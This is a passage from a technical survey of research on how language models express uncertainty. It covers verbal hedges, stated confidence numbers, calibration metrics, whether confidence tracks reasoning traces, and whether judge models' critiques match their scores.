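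A directive for the US intelligence community assigns a probability range to each phrase, such as 5–20% for "very unlikely", but Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) note in *Verbal probabilities* that such guidelines are often ignored. They tested with 924 participants whether presenting the phrases differently, such as by putting the range in brackets after each one, would bring readers closer to the intended meaning.

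Researchers who need a single value per phrase usually average many readers' ratings. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined a 2022 meta-analysis by Vogel and colleagues with three older studies into a table of 115 phrases, each based on an average of 336 human ratings. The table puts "likely" at 0.66, "very likely" at 0.85 and "almost certain" at 0.92. It also puts "I think" at 0.63 but "think" at 0.49, which suggests how much the values depend on details of the source studies.

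The average reading of a hedge can also be one that almost no one holds. In human studies, readings of "possible" split into two groups, one near 0 and one near 50. The mean in a standard compilation of 20 studies is about 37, between the two groups.

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, used that compilation to test 19 models. They gave each model eleven phrases, one at a time, and asked what probability each phrase meant, from 0 to 100. The models put the phrases in the same order as people do and agreed with people almost exactly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave most of the other phrases higher values than people did. The largest difference was for "possible", at about 51 for models and 37 for people.

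If a model uses "unlikely" for a somewhat higher probability than its readers do, a patient who reads that side effects are unlikely will be more reassured than the model's estimate justifies. The researchers suspected that the upward shift was larger for negative phrases such as "unlikely" and "improbable" than for "likely" and "probable". The extra shift was only about two points and of borderline significance, and they treat it as a suggestion.

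They also tested whether each model was consistent. They gave it a probability and asked for a matching phrase, then gave it the phrase in a separate query and asked for the probability. GPT-5.5's answers differed from the original probabilities by 4.5 points on average, and Llama 3 8B's differed by 27.7. Three other models also had average errors above 25 points, which is the error a model would get by always answering 50. One of the three was GPT-5.4 nano, a recent commercial model, so a small model can be a poor judge even if it is new.

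Asking for an explanation made most models' answers more consistent but occasionally led a model to answer the wrong question. In several trials, gpt-oss-20b estimated the probability that someone would type the text of the prompt, and in one of them it put "almost certain" at 1%.

Judge models may also score decisiveness partly by whether a statement matches their own knowledge. According to Petridis and colleagues, Belem and colleagues found that models assign an uncertainty phrase a higher probability when it accompanies a statement they take to be true, and that this effect is much larger in models than in people. A judge with this bias would give "Lyon is possibly the answer" a higher decisiveness score if Lyon fit its own knowledge. The score would then partly reflect whether the answer is right, when it is supposed to reflect only the wording.

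### Learning a phrase's level from the model's own answers

Reading a phrase in isolation is a different task from choosing one. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) studied the choice directly. They gave nine models a simulated forecast, for example of a flood, as 100 sampled probabilities. Each model had to describe the likelihood with one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain".

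The models usually chose the same phrase when they saw the same forecast again. But they often described a higher probability with a weaker phrase than they had used for a lower one. They did even worse at describing how uncertain the forecast itself was. Giving them the summary figures, instead of having them work these out from the samples, didn't solve the problem. The researchers conclude that the difficulty lies in putting the number into words. If so, a model could represent its own confidence well and still choose a phrase that misstates it.

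Instead of asking people or models what a phrase means, one can look at how often answers containing it are right. Duan and colleagues do this with a method called VOCAL. They prompt a model to reason step by step and to use uncertainty phrases from a list, and they record which phrases it uses and whether the answer is correct. Each phrase gets an adjustable level between 0 and 1, and an answer's level is the average over its phrases. The method then searches for the levels that minimise the following penalty, averaged over all answers:

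penalty = −log(level) for a right answer, −log(1 − level) for a wrong one

If every answer contained exactly one phrase, the best confidence level for a phrase would be the fraction of answers containing it that were right. If "probably" appeared in ten answers and seven were right, its level would be 0.7. An additional term pulls the levels of similarly worded phrases closer together, so that data on a common phrase can help set the level of a rare one.

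For GPT-4o on SciQ, a set of science questions, the learned levels differ greatly from the human ones:

| Phrase | Human average | Learned for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| absolutely certain | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |

I would not use these figures as a dictionary — no sensible reader would take GPT-4o's "likely" to mean "certainly wrong".

 

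Each level is probably based on few examples, since VOCAL learned from only 300 questions per dataset. Three phrases have a value of exactly 0.355 and three others have exactly 0.839, which also suggests sparse data. The table is more useful as evidence that human averages can be badly wrong for a given model than as a source of replacement values.

The learned levels predicted correctness better than the human values on questions outside the training set. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4o's hedges had an AUROC of 0.41 with the human values, so its wrong answers tended to sound more confident than its right ones. With the learned levels, the AUROC was about 0.6. The human values must therefore have ranked the answers wrongly, not just been too high or too low overall. In six comparisons with measures based on the token probabilities of a single answer, VOCAL scored between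 0.57 and 0.72 and did better in five.

VOCAL compares hedges with accuracy, while Liu and Cohan compare them with sampling consistency. A model might use "perhaps" for answers that it gives almost every time. That would mislead human readers, but someone who knew the model's habit could still interpret the word correctly if the habit was stable. To test for that stability, Liu and Cohan define a phrase's marker internal confidence as the average sampling consistency of the sentences in which the model uses it. They computed this value for 13 models on 11 datasets and treated the absence of a hedge as another phrase.

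Within one dataset, the values were fairly stable. Those from one set of questions differed from the confidence in individual sentences on new questions by 0.08 to 0.16 on average. When the researchers applied the values to another dataset, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29, partly because phrases tend to go with higher confidence on datasets where the model is more accurate. So even in the same model, "probably" can stand for different levels of confidence on easy and hard questions.

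The phrases were also bunched closely together, although the models' confidence in individual answers ranged from 0 to 1. Most models ranked their phrases similarly from one dataset to the next, with a rank correlation of at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13. Much of this agreement came from the difference between hedging and not hedging, so for most models, whether a sentence contains a hedge is more informative than which hedge it contains. When the researchers left out unhedged sentences, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, but for Qwen3-1.7B it stayed at about 0.78.

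Liu and Cohan also tried a MetaFaith-style metacognitive prompt on four models. In all four, the confidence levels behind the different phrases moved even closer together. This is consistent with the suspicion that such prompts raise cMFG partly by adding hedges everywhere, but doesn't prove it.

### How much of the disagreement is translation error

Suppose GPT-4o answers a science question with "very likely" and gives a confidence of 85. The words and the number match exactly if "very likely" is converted to a number using the human average, but they are about 50 points apart if it is converted using the level that VOCAL learned.

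Which table to use depends on the purpose. Human averages estimate what a typical reader will take from the answer. If readers take a phrase to mean 85% and the model's rating is also 85%, they get the same message from both. Learned levels measure how often this model is right when it uses the phrase, which is what an automated system needs. Tao and colleagues built their converter from human confidence scores, so it estimates how readers interpret phrases. A study that uses human values to conclude that the model's words misrepresent its internal confidence is applying readers' interpretations to a question about the model, and part of the disagreement it reports may be an error in converting words to numbers.

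Translation error mostly affects hedged answers, however. When a model states an answer without hedging and contradicts it in half of its further attempts, misread hedges can't explain the gap between the confidence it conveys and its consistency. This was the usual case in both studies of faithfulness when the prompt didn't ask for uncertainty.

### What unprompted hedges predict

Ordinary users rarely ask a model to hedge, so the hedges it adds unprompted matter most to them. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, measured these unprompted hedges in five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. They asked 142 factual questions in two forms, one complete and one missing a key piece of information. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Anyone answering the second version has to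 guess who the chief is.

The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on about a third of the incomplete questions. When they did answer, they were wrong on 39.1% of the complete versions and 52.0% of the incomplete ones. Across both versions, 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge.

Hedges did contain some information. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, and a hedged answer was wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for an unhedged one. But a signal that is absent from most errors can't separate them well from correct answers. If we count only whether an answer has a hedge, the AUROC follows directly from the two rates:

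AUROC = 0.5 + (0.247 − 0.111) ÷ 2 = 0.57

The researchers' three-level scale (hedged, qualified and assertive) scored 0.56. The hedges that Duan and colleagues asked for scored higher in most cases, at 0.57 to 0.72, but they used different models and questions and fitted the levels to the task.

The models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to questions with missing information and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that was not statistically significant. They named an assumed subject or noted that something was missing in only 27 of their 471 answers to incomplete questions.

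The study's setup probably reduced hedging, because the prompt asked for accurate and concise answers and the models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. The coding rules also grouped "likely" with plain statements, so "no hedge" includes some weak hedges. The share of wrong answers without a hedge ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super, which suggests it depends a good deal on the model.

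The two human raters initially agreed only moderately on how to code the hedges (a kappa of 0.498, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). After rereading the definitions and scoring again, they agreed completely. They could still agree and be wrong, because on another part of the task both had counted requests for clarification as wrong answers, and the researchers had to relabel 247 responses. A request such as "I'm not sure which team you mean" looks like a hedge, but it doesn't contain an answer that the model could be unsure about.

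Readers' confidence in an answer depends on the length of its explanation as well as its hedges. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers and colleagues had people read a model's explanation and judge how likely its answer was to be correct. With the models' standard explanations, people's confidence was much worse calibrated than the models' own, and on multiple-choice questions this was mainly because people trusted the answers too much. Petridis and colleagues cite another finding from the same work, that longer explanations made people more confident whether or not the answer was more accurate. A decisiveness score based on hedges would miss this effect, because two answers with the same "probably" could leave readers with different levels of confidence if one had a longer explanation.

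Research on model activations offers a possible reason why a model's hedging doesn't always match its uncertainty. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) treats hedging as a direction in a model's activation space, and steering along such a direction changes how tentative the answer sounds. Sadi and colleagues cite this work for the finding that verbal uncertainty agrees only moderately with internal uncertainty. A model could then be unsure of an answer without its activations moving far in the direction that produces words like "probably".

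That would make the problem partly correctable, since one could adjust the hedging to match the model's uncertainty without teaching it new facts. Yona and colleagues consider this kind of steering promising, along with prompting and fine-tuning, though steering requires access to the model's weights.

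## Does the number take account of the reasoning that precedes it?

Many current models write a long reasoning trace before they give an answer and a number. If the trace is full of second thoughts and the number is 95, the number might reflect those second thoughts, or it might have been 95 without them. A reader can skip the trace if the number reflects them, but otherwise the trace contains information that the number lacks.

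The position of the number in the text doesn't settle this. *CALIBER* (2026), a method for calibrating confidence both before and after reasoning, distinguishes two probabilities:

confidence before reasoning = probability of being right, given the question

confidence after answering = probability of being right, given the question, the trace and the answer

A number written after a reasoning trace ought to take account of that reasoning, but a model could also write 90 after every geometry problem because it usually solves them.

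### Better numbers after slow reasoning

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with their ordinary, instruction-tuned counterparts. Each model worked through a question, assessed its confidence step by step and then chose one of ten levels, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". Some reasoning models tended to skip the assessment, so the researchers inserted a sentence that made them do it.

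In 33 of the 36 combinations of model and dataset, the reasoning model did better on ECE, AUROC and the Brier score. Higher accuracy can't explain all of this, because two of the datasets consist of short factual questions on which reasoning helps little. On one of them, TriviaQA, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was right about as often as its counterpart (82% compared with 81%), but its ECE was 0.029 compared with 0.084, and its AUROC was 0.78 compared with 0.68. The count of 33 may be slightly off, because the main tables give identical figures in every column for two different models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, which looks like a copying mistake. The advantage for reasoning models also appears in the other four models.

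To see when the improvement happens, Yoon and colleagues cut each trace off after 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and made the model answer. The reasoning models' calibration improved fairly steadily along the trace, while the ordinary models showed no consistent trend. In one example, the model gave the same correct answer, the Athenian reformer Cleisthenes, wherever the researchers stopped it. Its confidence rose after the trace mentioned a supporting detail, fell when the trace considered Pericles instead, and rose again when the trace rejected him. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* reports a similar build-up in the activations of the reasoning model Magistral Small, where probes could read confidence increasingly well along the trace and best at its last token.

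The researchers then used GPT-4.1 to rewrite the traces of one model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, without certain components, and asked that model for a new answer and confidence level. In a separate test, they removed the confidence assessment by cutting off that part of the trace.

| Trace the model saw | TriviaQA: ECE | TriviaQA: AUROC | NonambigQA: ECE | NonambigQA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
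| Without the confidence assessment | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without hedges | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Removing the alternatives and the backtracking worsened the results most. ECE returned to roughly what it was when there was no reasoning trace, and AUROC fell. Explicit reasoning about confidence made little difference, so the useful part of the trace seems to be the reasoning about the question.

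Removing the hedges made the model overconfident, so the hedges had been lowering its ratings. But the ratings also ranked the answers better without them. Yoon and colleagues explain that on TriviaQA the model now rated almost every answer either 95% or 65%, and that most answers at 95% were right and most at 65% were wrong. Using fewer ratings can't by itself improve a sound ranking, since it mainly creates ties. Some hedges must have moved the original ratings in the wrong direction, unless GPT-4.1's own knowledge of the answers influenced how it rewrote the text.

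Calibration depended more on the kind of reasoning than on the amount. It did not reliably improve when the researchers added "Wait," to the end of a finished trace to make the model continue. Ordinary models that saw three examples of slow, exploratory reasoning became better calibrated on both sets of factual questions, and GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029. *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) cites a related result by Podolak and Verma (2025) that reasoning traces bring out signs of confidence that are missing when a model answers directly.

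### Numbers that stay the same when the answer changes

All of these experiments compare averages over many questions. A more direct test is to keep the question fixed, alter the reasoning the model appears to have written, and see whether the number changes.

Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, tested whether a model's confidence rating depends on the answer being rated. They gave Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B the same question with different answers, up to 30 answers per TriviaQA question, and recorded the probability of every possible confidence rating. For most pairs of answers, the two sets of probabilities were nearly the same. In Llama and a third model, Mistral 7B, the ratings also stayed high when the researchers replaced the answer with meaningless padding.

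Similar ratings for two different answers aren't always a fault, because both answers may be wrong and deserve the same low rating. But the ratings also hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.56 across three small models and three datasets. Telling the models to consider their own answer helped only a little.

Training helped much more. Seo and colleagues gave each model a right and a wrong answer to the same question and penalised it for rating them too similarly or for not rating the right one higher. Gemma's AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.53 to 0.77 and its ECE fell from 0.22 to 0.06, with almost no change in accuracy. Llama's and Mistral's ratings now fell when padding replaced the answer. ConfTuner improves the ratings without such pairs, by training the probabilities of the confidence tokens against correctness. It reached an AUROC of 0.83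 with Gemma on TriviaQA.

This seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding that replacing the answer sharply reduced the lean towards high numbers. But they had selected questions on which the correct answer produced a sharp fall, while Seo and colleagues looked at all pairs of answers. Neither group found that the number depended much on whether the answer was right.

### Three tests of the whole trace

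The models in *ADVICE* gave short answers without a reasoning trace. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) extended the test to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They divided each response into a description of the image, a chain of reasoning and an answer, followed by a confidence rating from 0 to 10. They mainly compared Qwen3-VL, in versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters, with VL-Calibration, the same model after reinforcement learning designed to improve its confidence ratings.

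In the swapping test, they replaced one part of the response and left the others alone. The table gives the share of swaps after which the probabilities of the ratings were nearly unchanged, for the 4B models on four sets of visual mathematics problems:

| Part replaced | Qwen3-VL | VL-Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Image description | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

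The figures for the answer are the most worrying, because a new answer after unchanged reasoning will often contradict that reasoning. The other two rows are weaker evidence than they look. The model that wrote the replacements was told to keep the final answer the same and image descriptions consistent with the image, and confidence should stay about the same when one sound explanation replaces another. Also, in the base model, replacing the reasoning did change the ratings noticeably about four times out of five.

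Yang and colleagues conclude that calibration training can make the number less dependent on the trace. This effect was clear in the 4B model but less clear in the 8B model, where the share of ratings that stayed the same after a new image description rose only from 64–73% to 70–79%. They say the other training methods they tested reduced the problem without removing it, so the increase may be specific to VL-Calibration.

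The masking test blocked the model from attending to a growing share of its own trace when it wrote the number. Confidence fell modestly as the masked share rose from 0% to 75%, then rose again at 100%. If the model relied on the trace, confidence should have fallen steadily. A possible explanation is that a partly masked trace looks like a bad trace to the model, but with no trace at all, the model falls back on a default confidence for the question and answer.

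The third test used the model's hesitations, such as "wait", "let me recheck" and "I made a mistake". At least one appeared in 22.5% of the base model's traces and in 57.2% of VL-Calibration's. For each one, the researchers cut the trace just before the hesitation and again at the end of the sentence containing it, added the original final answer both times, and compared the model's confidence at the two points. Confidence changed by at most 0.02 for 78.5% of hesitations in the base model and 49.0% in VL-Calibration. Confidence did not fall systematically in either model. In one trace, the base model hesitated six times, gave a wrong answer and rated its confidence 9 out of 10.

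Confidence can reasonably rise or fall after a recheck, because some rechecks find a mistake and others confirm the result. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work which found that reflections after an answer mostly confirm it. The test would be more informative if it separated "wait" from "I made a mistake", because the second should lower confidence unless the model then corrects the error.

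### The Trajectory-Grounding Score

Yang and colleagues propose two versions of a Trajectory-Grounding Score (TGS) to measure how much confidence depends on the trace. Both use the probability-weighted average rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

TGS-self = average of (confidence with the trace visible − confidence with the trace masked)

TGS-pair = average of (confidence after a good trace − confidence after a flawed trace)

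For TGS-pair, another model writes a good response to each question, and the researchers introduce a single error into the image description, the reasoning or the answer. An error in the reasoning leaves the final answer as it was, so a model that checks only the answer would give both versions the same rating. Averaged over ten benchmarks, the results were:

| Model | ECE | AUROC | TGS-self | TGS-pair |
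|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 0.432 | 0.537 | 0.043 | 0.059 |
| VL-Calibration 4B | 0.116 | 0.764 | −0.012 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.402 | 0.561 | 0.079 | 0.084 |
| VL-Calibration 8B | 0.081 | 0.768 | −0.018 | 0.065 |

Training greatly improved ECE and AUROC, but both versions of the TGS went down. To see how this can happen, suppose a model gets 90 of 100 easy questions right and 40 of 100 hard ones. It doesn't use its traces, but it can tell easy questions from hard ones, and it writes 90 after every easy question and 40 after every hard one.

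Its ECE is exactly zero, because each number matches the accuracy of its group. Its AUROC is also respectable at 0.77, about what VL-Calibration scored. Of the 9,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer has the higher number in 5,400 and the lower number in 400. The other 3,300 are ties, which count half, so the AUROC is (5,400 + 1,650) ÷ 9,100. Yet the number doesn't help find the ten mistakes among the easy questions, and both versions of the TGS would be zero.

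The example doesn't prove that VL-Calibration works this way, and a TGS near zero has other possible causes. TGS-self averages increases and decreases together, so if the trace raised confidence by 0.2 on half the questions and lowered it by 0.2 on the other half, the score would be zero even though the trace had changed every number. A model could even get a negative score because it lowers its confidence when its traces contain doubts. The 4B model's −0.012 is also statistically indistinguishable from zero.

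TGS-pair avoids this cancellation because the researchers know which trace is flawed. But the flaws are small, changing a median of 1.3% of the words in the reasoning. Even with both versions side by side, a separate judge model picked out the flawed one in only 72% to 76% of pairs. A model may therefore have a low TGS-pair because it failed to detect the error, even if its rating depends on the trace.

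### When confidence follows the trace too closely

Depending on the trace isn't always an advantage. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) found that reasoning raised token-probability confidence in vision-language models whether or not the answer was right. If a trace has already reached "3 inches", that final answer is very predictable. Its high probability shows that it fits the trace, which may be wrong.

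They measured how well the model's confidence identifies which answers to withhold, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, asking Qwen3-VL-8B to reason before answering raised its accuracy from 64% to 70% but lowered this score from 0.43 to 0.22. A version of the model trained specially for reasoning was right 80% of the time but scored only 0.01.

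To test their explanation, the researchers masked every mention of the final answer in the trace and recalculated that answer's probability. On a set of open-ended questions about images, the score rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 that the model achieved without reasoning. Masking the same number of random words raised it only to 0.21.

Welch and colleagues also showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was correct, and took the probability of "yes" as its confidence. This measure is closer to a stated number, and reasoning did not systematically inflate it. With reasoning, the measure's quality score rose from 0.47 to 0.56 on MathVista but fell from 0.71 to 0.31 on a set of pet photographs. Agreement among ten sampled answers fared better, with its score rising from 0.35 to 0.68 on MathVista.

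This also makes token probabilities a poorer measure for reasoning models. In the models Kumaran tested without reasoning, calibrated token probabilities consistently separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did. With reasoning, stated confidence did better in four of seven comparisons.

Text outside the trace can also influence the number. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) showed the model the same partial traces in different contexts and asked how confident it was in them. Its confidence was lower on average when it saw the problem without the additional context, so the number did not depend only on the quality of the reasoning.

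### Is "wait" only a habit?

If "wait" is just a phrase that a model picked up in training, the model makes no mistake by keeping its confidence unchanged after writing it. Kou and colleagues provide good evidence for that premise. They tracked the word through the training of many open models. In 18 cases where reinforcement learning started from a base model that didn't use "wait", accuracy on mathematics problems rose by a median of 43 points, but the word stayed nearly absent in 17. When developers instead fine-tuned such models on written reasoning traces, 13 of 14 adopted it.

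How often a model writes "wait" depends a good deal on its training. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) finds that models with reasoning training acknowledge uncertainty in 25% to 85% of responses, against 4% to 28% for comparable models without it. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) attributes about 97% of the detected moments of reflection in DeepSeek-R1's outputs to the word "wait".

But a word learned from others can still indicate something. People also learn to say "wait" from others, and they still tend to say it when something seems wrong. Kou and colleagues tested this in a model by giving it a series of correct steps, or the same steps with one arithmetic error, and checking whether it wrote "wait" or a similar word within two sentences. Reinforcement learning made the open model OLMo-3's use of such words more sensitive to errors, but it also made the model readier to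 use them, as in "Wait, 2 is 2/1," from one of its traces.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) looked for words like these before and after the point at which a model settles on its answer. "Wait" and "but" were among the most common on both sides, so they don't reliably show that the answer is still open. Repeated calculations and self-contradictions may be more useful signs of trouble. *Know When to Stop* (2026) compared traces of similar length from a small model on competition mathematics problems and found more of both in the traces with wrong answers. But the comparison covered only 30 problems, and traces of equal length can still come from problems of different difficulty.

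The right adjustment could be small. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model is right 80% of the time, and "wait" appears in 60% of its wrong traces and 50% of its right ones. Seeing the word should then lower confidence from 80% to 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.12), or about 77%, so a drop of 0.02 after a hesitation would be nearly correct. The objection is therefore a strong reason not to treat each unchanged number as an error, but a much weaker defense of a number that stays high through a whole trace of failed checks.

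### Adding the hedges to the number

Whether the words in a trace contain information that the number lacks can be tested by combining them. Pandey and colleagues do this with a hedge-to-verify ratio:

ratio = number of hedges ÷ (number of checking phrases + 1)

Hedges here are words like "maybe", "perhaps" and "not sure", and checking phrases are ones like "let me check". The idea is that doubt matters less if the model then does something about it. Because models differ in vocabulary, the method builds a separate word list for each from 90 of its traces, without needing to know which answers were right. It then combines the ratio with the stated number:

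SELFDOUBT score = z(−ratio) + z(stated number), where z(x) = (x − average) ÷ standard deviation

With the minus sign, a higher value of either term means more confidence, and standardizing puts the two terms on the same scale. For example, a trace might have six hedges and two checking phrases, giving a ratio of 6 ÷ 3 = 2, and be followed by a stated number of 90. If the model's ratios average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the first term is −2. If its numbers average 85 with a standard deviation of 10, the second is +0.5. The total is −1.5, so this answer is less trustworthy than the model's average answer, even though its number is above average.

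Across seven models and three multiple-choice benchmarks, the mean AUROC was 0.751 for the ratio alone, 0.745 for the stated number and 0.790 for the SELFDOUBT score. Semantic entropy, which needed ten sampled responses per question, reached 0.741. Averaging the published results for each model over the three benchmarks shows where the improvement comes from:

| Model | Ratio | Stated number | SELFDOUBT score |
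|---|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| GPT OSS 20B | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

For GPT OSS 120B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the hedges are informative but add almost no information beyond the number, as one would expect if the number already reflected the hedges, or at least whatever makes the model hedge. For the two Qwen models and Gemini, the hedges contain a good deal of information that the number lacks. In Qwen3 4B, the number is so weak that including it slightly lowers the score. Whether the number takes account of the trace may therefore depend on the model, even among text models that all write traces.

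Answers whose traces contained no hedges were right 96.1% of the time, compared with about 80% for all answers. These traces made up 25% of the total, ranging from 1% for Gemini to 53% for Claude. The researchers re-examined the 54 apparent errors in this group and attributed all but eight to faulty answer keys, grading problems or ambiguous questions. Adjusting for these problems would raise the accuracy to 99.4%, which is probably too high because the researchers did not re-examine the answers marked as right.

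The absence of a hedge means much less in a short answer than in a long trace, because a long trace gives a model many more opportunities to hedge. In the experiment by Sadi and colleagues, where models had little or no room to reason, 40% of the unhedged answers were wrong, though the questions were also different.

These results are better evidence for the value of hedges in general than for the value of "wait", which isn't among the paper's examples. The ratio also depends on style, so a prompt that discouraged hedging could lower it without improving the answers. Pandey and colleagues did not test for this. For Claude, Grok and Gemini, they could see only summaries of the reasoning, which may omit hedges. The AUROCs also compare answers to different questions, so the ratio may partly measure how hard a question is, as the numbers do in the invented example of easy and hard questions.

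### What would reconcile the findings

The findings conflict less if the trace mainly improves the model's estimate of how hard the question is. A trace about an Athenian reformer that mentions Pericles and two other candidates shows that the question has several plausible answers, so the model can lower its number. That would produce the better calibration that Yoon and colleagues found. But a better estimate of difficulty wouldn't help the model detect a wrong ratio in line four of a calculation, which is the kind of error TGS-pair tests for.

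The studies also changed the traces by very different amounts. Yoon and colleagues removed every hedge or every alternative at once, while Yang and colleagues looked at one hesitation at a time. Small effects could add up over a long trace, and 18% of the base model's hesitating traces contained ten or more hesitations. But this can't be the full explanation, because the small effects had no consistent direction and would partly cancel out.

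Model size and training probably matter too. The models in the favorable study had about 32 billion parameters, and the advantage of reasoning models grew with size. The unfavorable results come from models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, some of which did not reason. Images add a further difficulty because the vision-language models' confidence was least sensitive to errors in the image description. A model that has misread a diagram can reason from the misreading without any sign of doubt.

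The task can make a difference even for the same model. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) added stated confidence to a score computed from reasoning traces. For a Claude model, this raised AUROC by 0.112 on one multiple-choice benchmark, MMLU-Pro, but by only 0.006 on another, GPQA. When asked repeatedly, the model gave much more stable ratings on MMLU-Pro than on GPQA.

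None of the studies gave large text-only reasoning models both a sound and a flawed trace for the same question, which would help distinguish between these explanations. If the number reflects only the question's difficulty, it should be about the same after both traces. If model size or the absence of images matters, the number should be clearly lower after the flawed trace.

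## When a judge model's critique and its score disagree

The numbers discussed so far mostly express a model's confidence in its own answer. A judge model's score rates someone else's work, and the critique beside it should explain the score. The critique lists specific faults and merits, so a reader can check whether they justify the score. But developers often put the score on a leaderboard or use it as a training reward without anyone reading the critique.

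### From a rubric to a score

Many judges work from a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. In the set-up that Zhang and colleagues study in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (a different team from the one that compared 30 models' confidence), the judge takes one criterion at a time, writes a critique and decides whether the response meets the criterion. Some criteria describe faults and carry negative points. The verdicts then combine into a score:

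score = points of all criteria met ÷ sum of the positive points

Suppose a rubric for a medical answer gives 5 points for naming the right drug and 3 for mentioning its main side effect, and takes off 4 for recommending an unsafe dose. An answer that names the drug, omits the side effect and recommends an unsafe dose scores (5 − 4) ÷ 8, or about 0.13. If the judge wrongly decides that the dose is safe, the score rises to 0.63.

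A judge model may miss an error, describe it correctly but take off too few points, or settle on a score first and then write a critique to fit. If it misses an error, its critique and score can still agree. In one of the exam answers that Mao and colleagues collected, a student wrote a fragment of a derivation and left the second half of the problem blank. Gemini 3 Pro mistook the fragment for a complete solution by another method, called it "an efficient alternative" and awarded 7 points out of 14, while the expert awarded 1.

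### An error that costs too little

In another student's answer, the judge noticed an error but gave it too little weight in the score. The problem defines a sequence whose first term is an unknown number t. Each later term is one more than three times the sum of all the terms before it. In part one, the student has to determine when the sequence is geometric, meaning that each term is the same multiple of the one before. In part two, the student has to find a formula for the sum of a related sequence.

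The student worked out the first three terms (t, 3t + 1 and 12t + 4) and correctly found that t must be 1. But this shows only that the first three terms fit the pattern, and a proof has to cover every term. In part two, the student forgot the first term when adding up powers of 4. The first two terms of the student's sequence add up to 8, but the student's formula gives 3.

Gemini's critique identified both errors. It deducted 1 of 7 points for the incomplete proof and 3 of 7 for the wrong sum, leaving 10 out of 14. The expert gave 5. Checking the critique against the score would reveal no problem, because the deductions add up. The 5-point gap comes from how many points to deduct for the errors, and Mao and colleagues conclude that in such cases the judge has less trouble detecting errors than applying the examiners' standard.

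The expert's scores were fairly consistent with a second examiner's. When the second examiner re-marked 50 of the answers, the two gave the same score 82% of the time and never differed by 2 points or more. Gemini matched the expert on 37.7% of all answers and was off by at least 2 points on 28.7%. Mao and colleagues sorted 64 of these larger disagreements by cause and attributed 26 to how severely to penalize an error, 20 to gaps in the logic, and 18 to skipped steps or unusual presentation. These categories don't separate errors that the judge named from errors that it missed, so they don't show how often the judge named an error but deducted too little for it.

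Adding a verification step didn't help. The share of scores that were off by at least 2 points rose from 28.7% to 34.8%. This makes sense if the judge already identifies the errors but gives more partial credit than the expert. It is more surprising that the judge's exact agreement with the expert stayed below 40% even when it was given two graded answers to the same problem, which should have shown it how many points to deduct for an error.

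### How to audit a critique against its score

A consistency audit infers a verdict from the judge's critique and compares it with the verdict the judge gave. It does not assess the quality of the work being judged.

One way to do this is to use a second model, as Zhang and colleagues do. Their auditor, GPT-OSS-120B, accepts a verdict of "true" only if the critique supports every required part of the criterion, and "false" only if the critique identifies at least one part that is missing or wrong. A critique too vague to support either verdict counts as inconsistent. For scores from 0 to 10, the auditor checks whether the number reasonably summarizes the critique. Its instructions are to allow small differences and not to reject a score just because it would have given a different one. Under these rules, Gemini's 10 out of 14 would probably pass.

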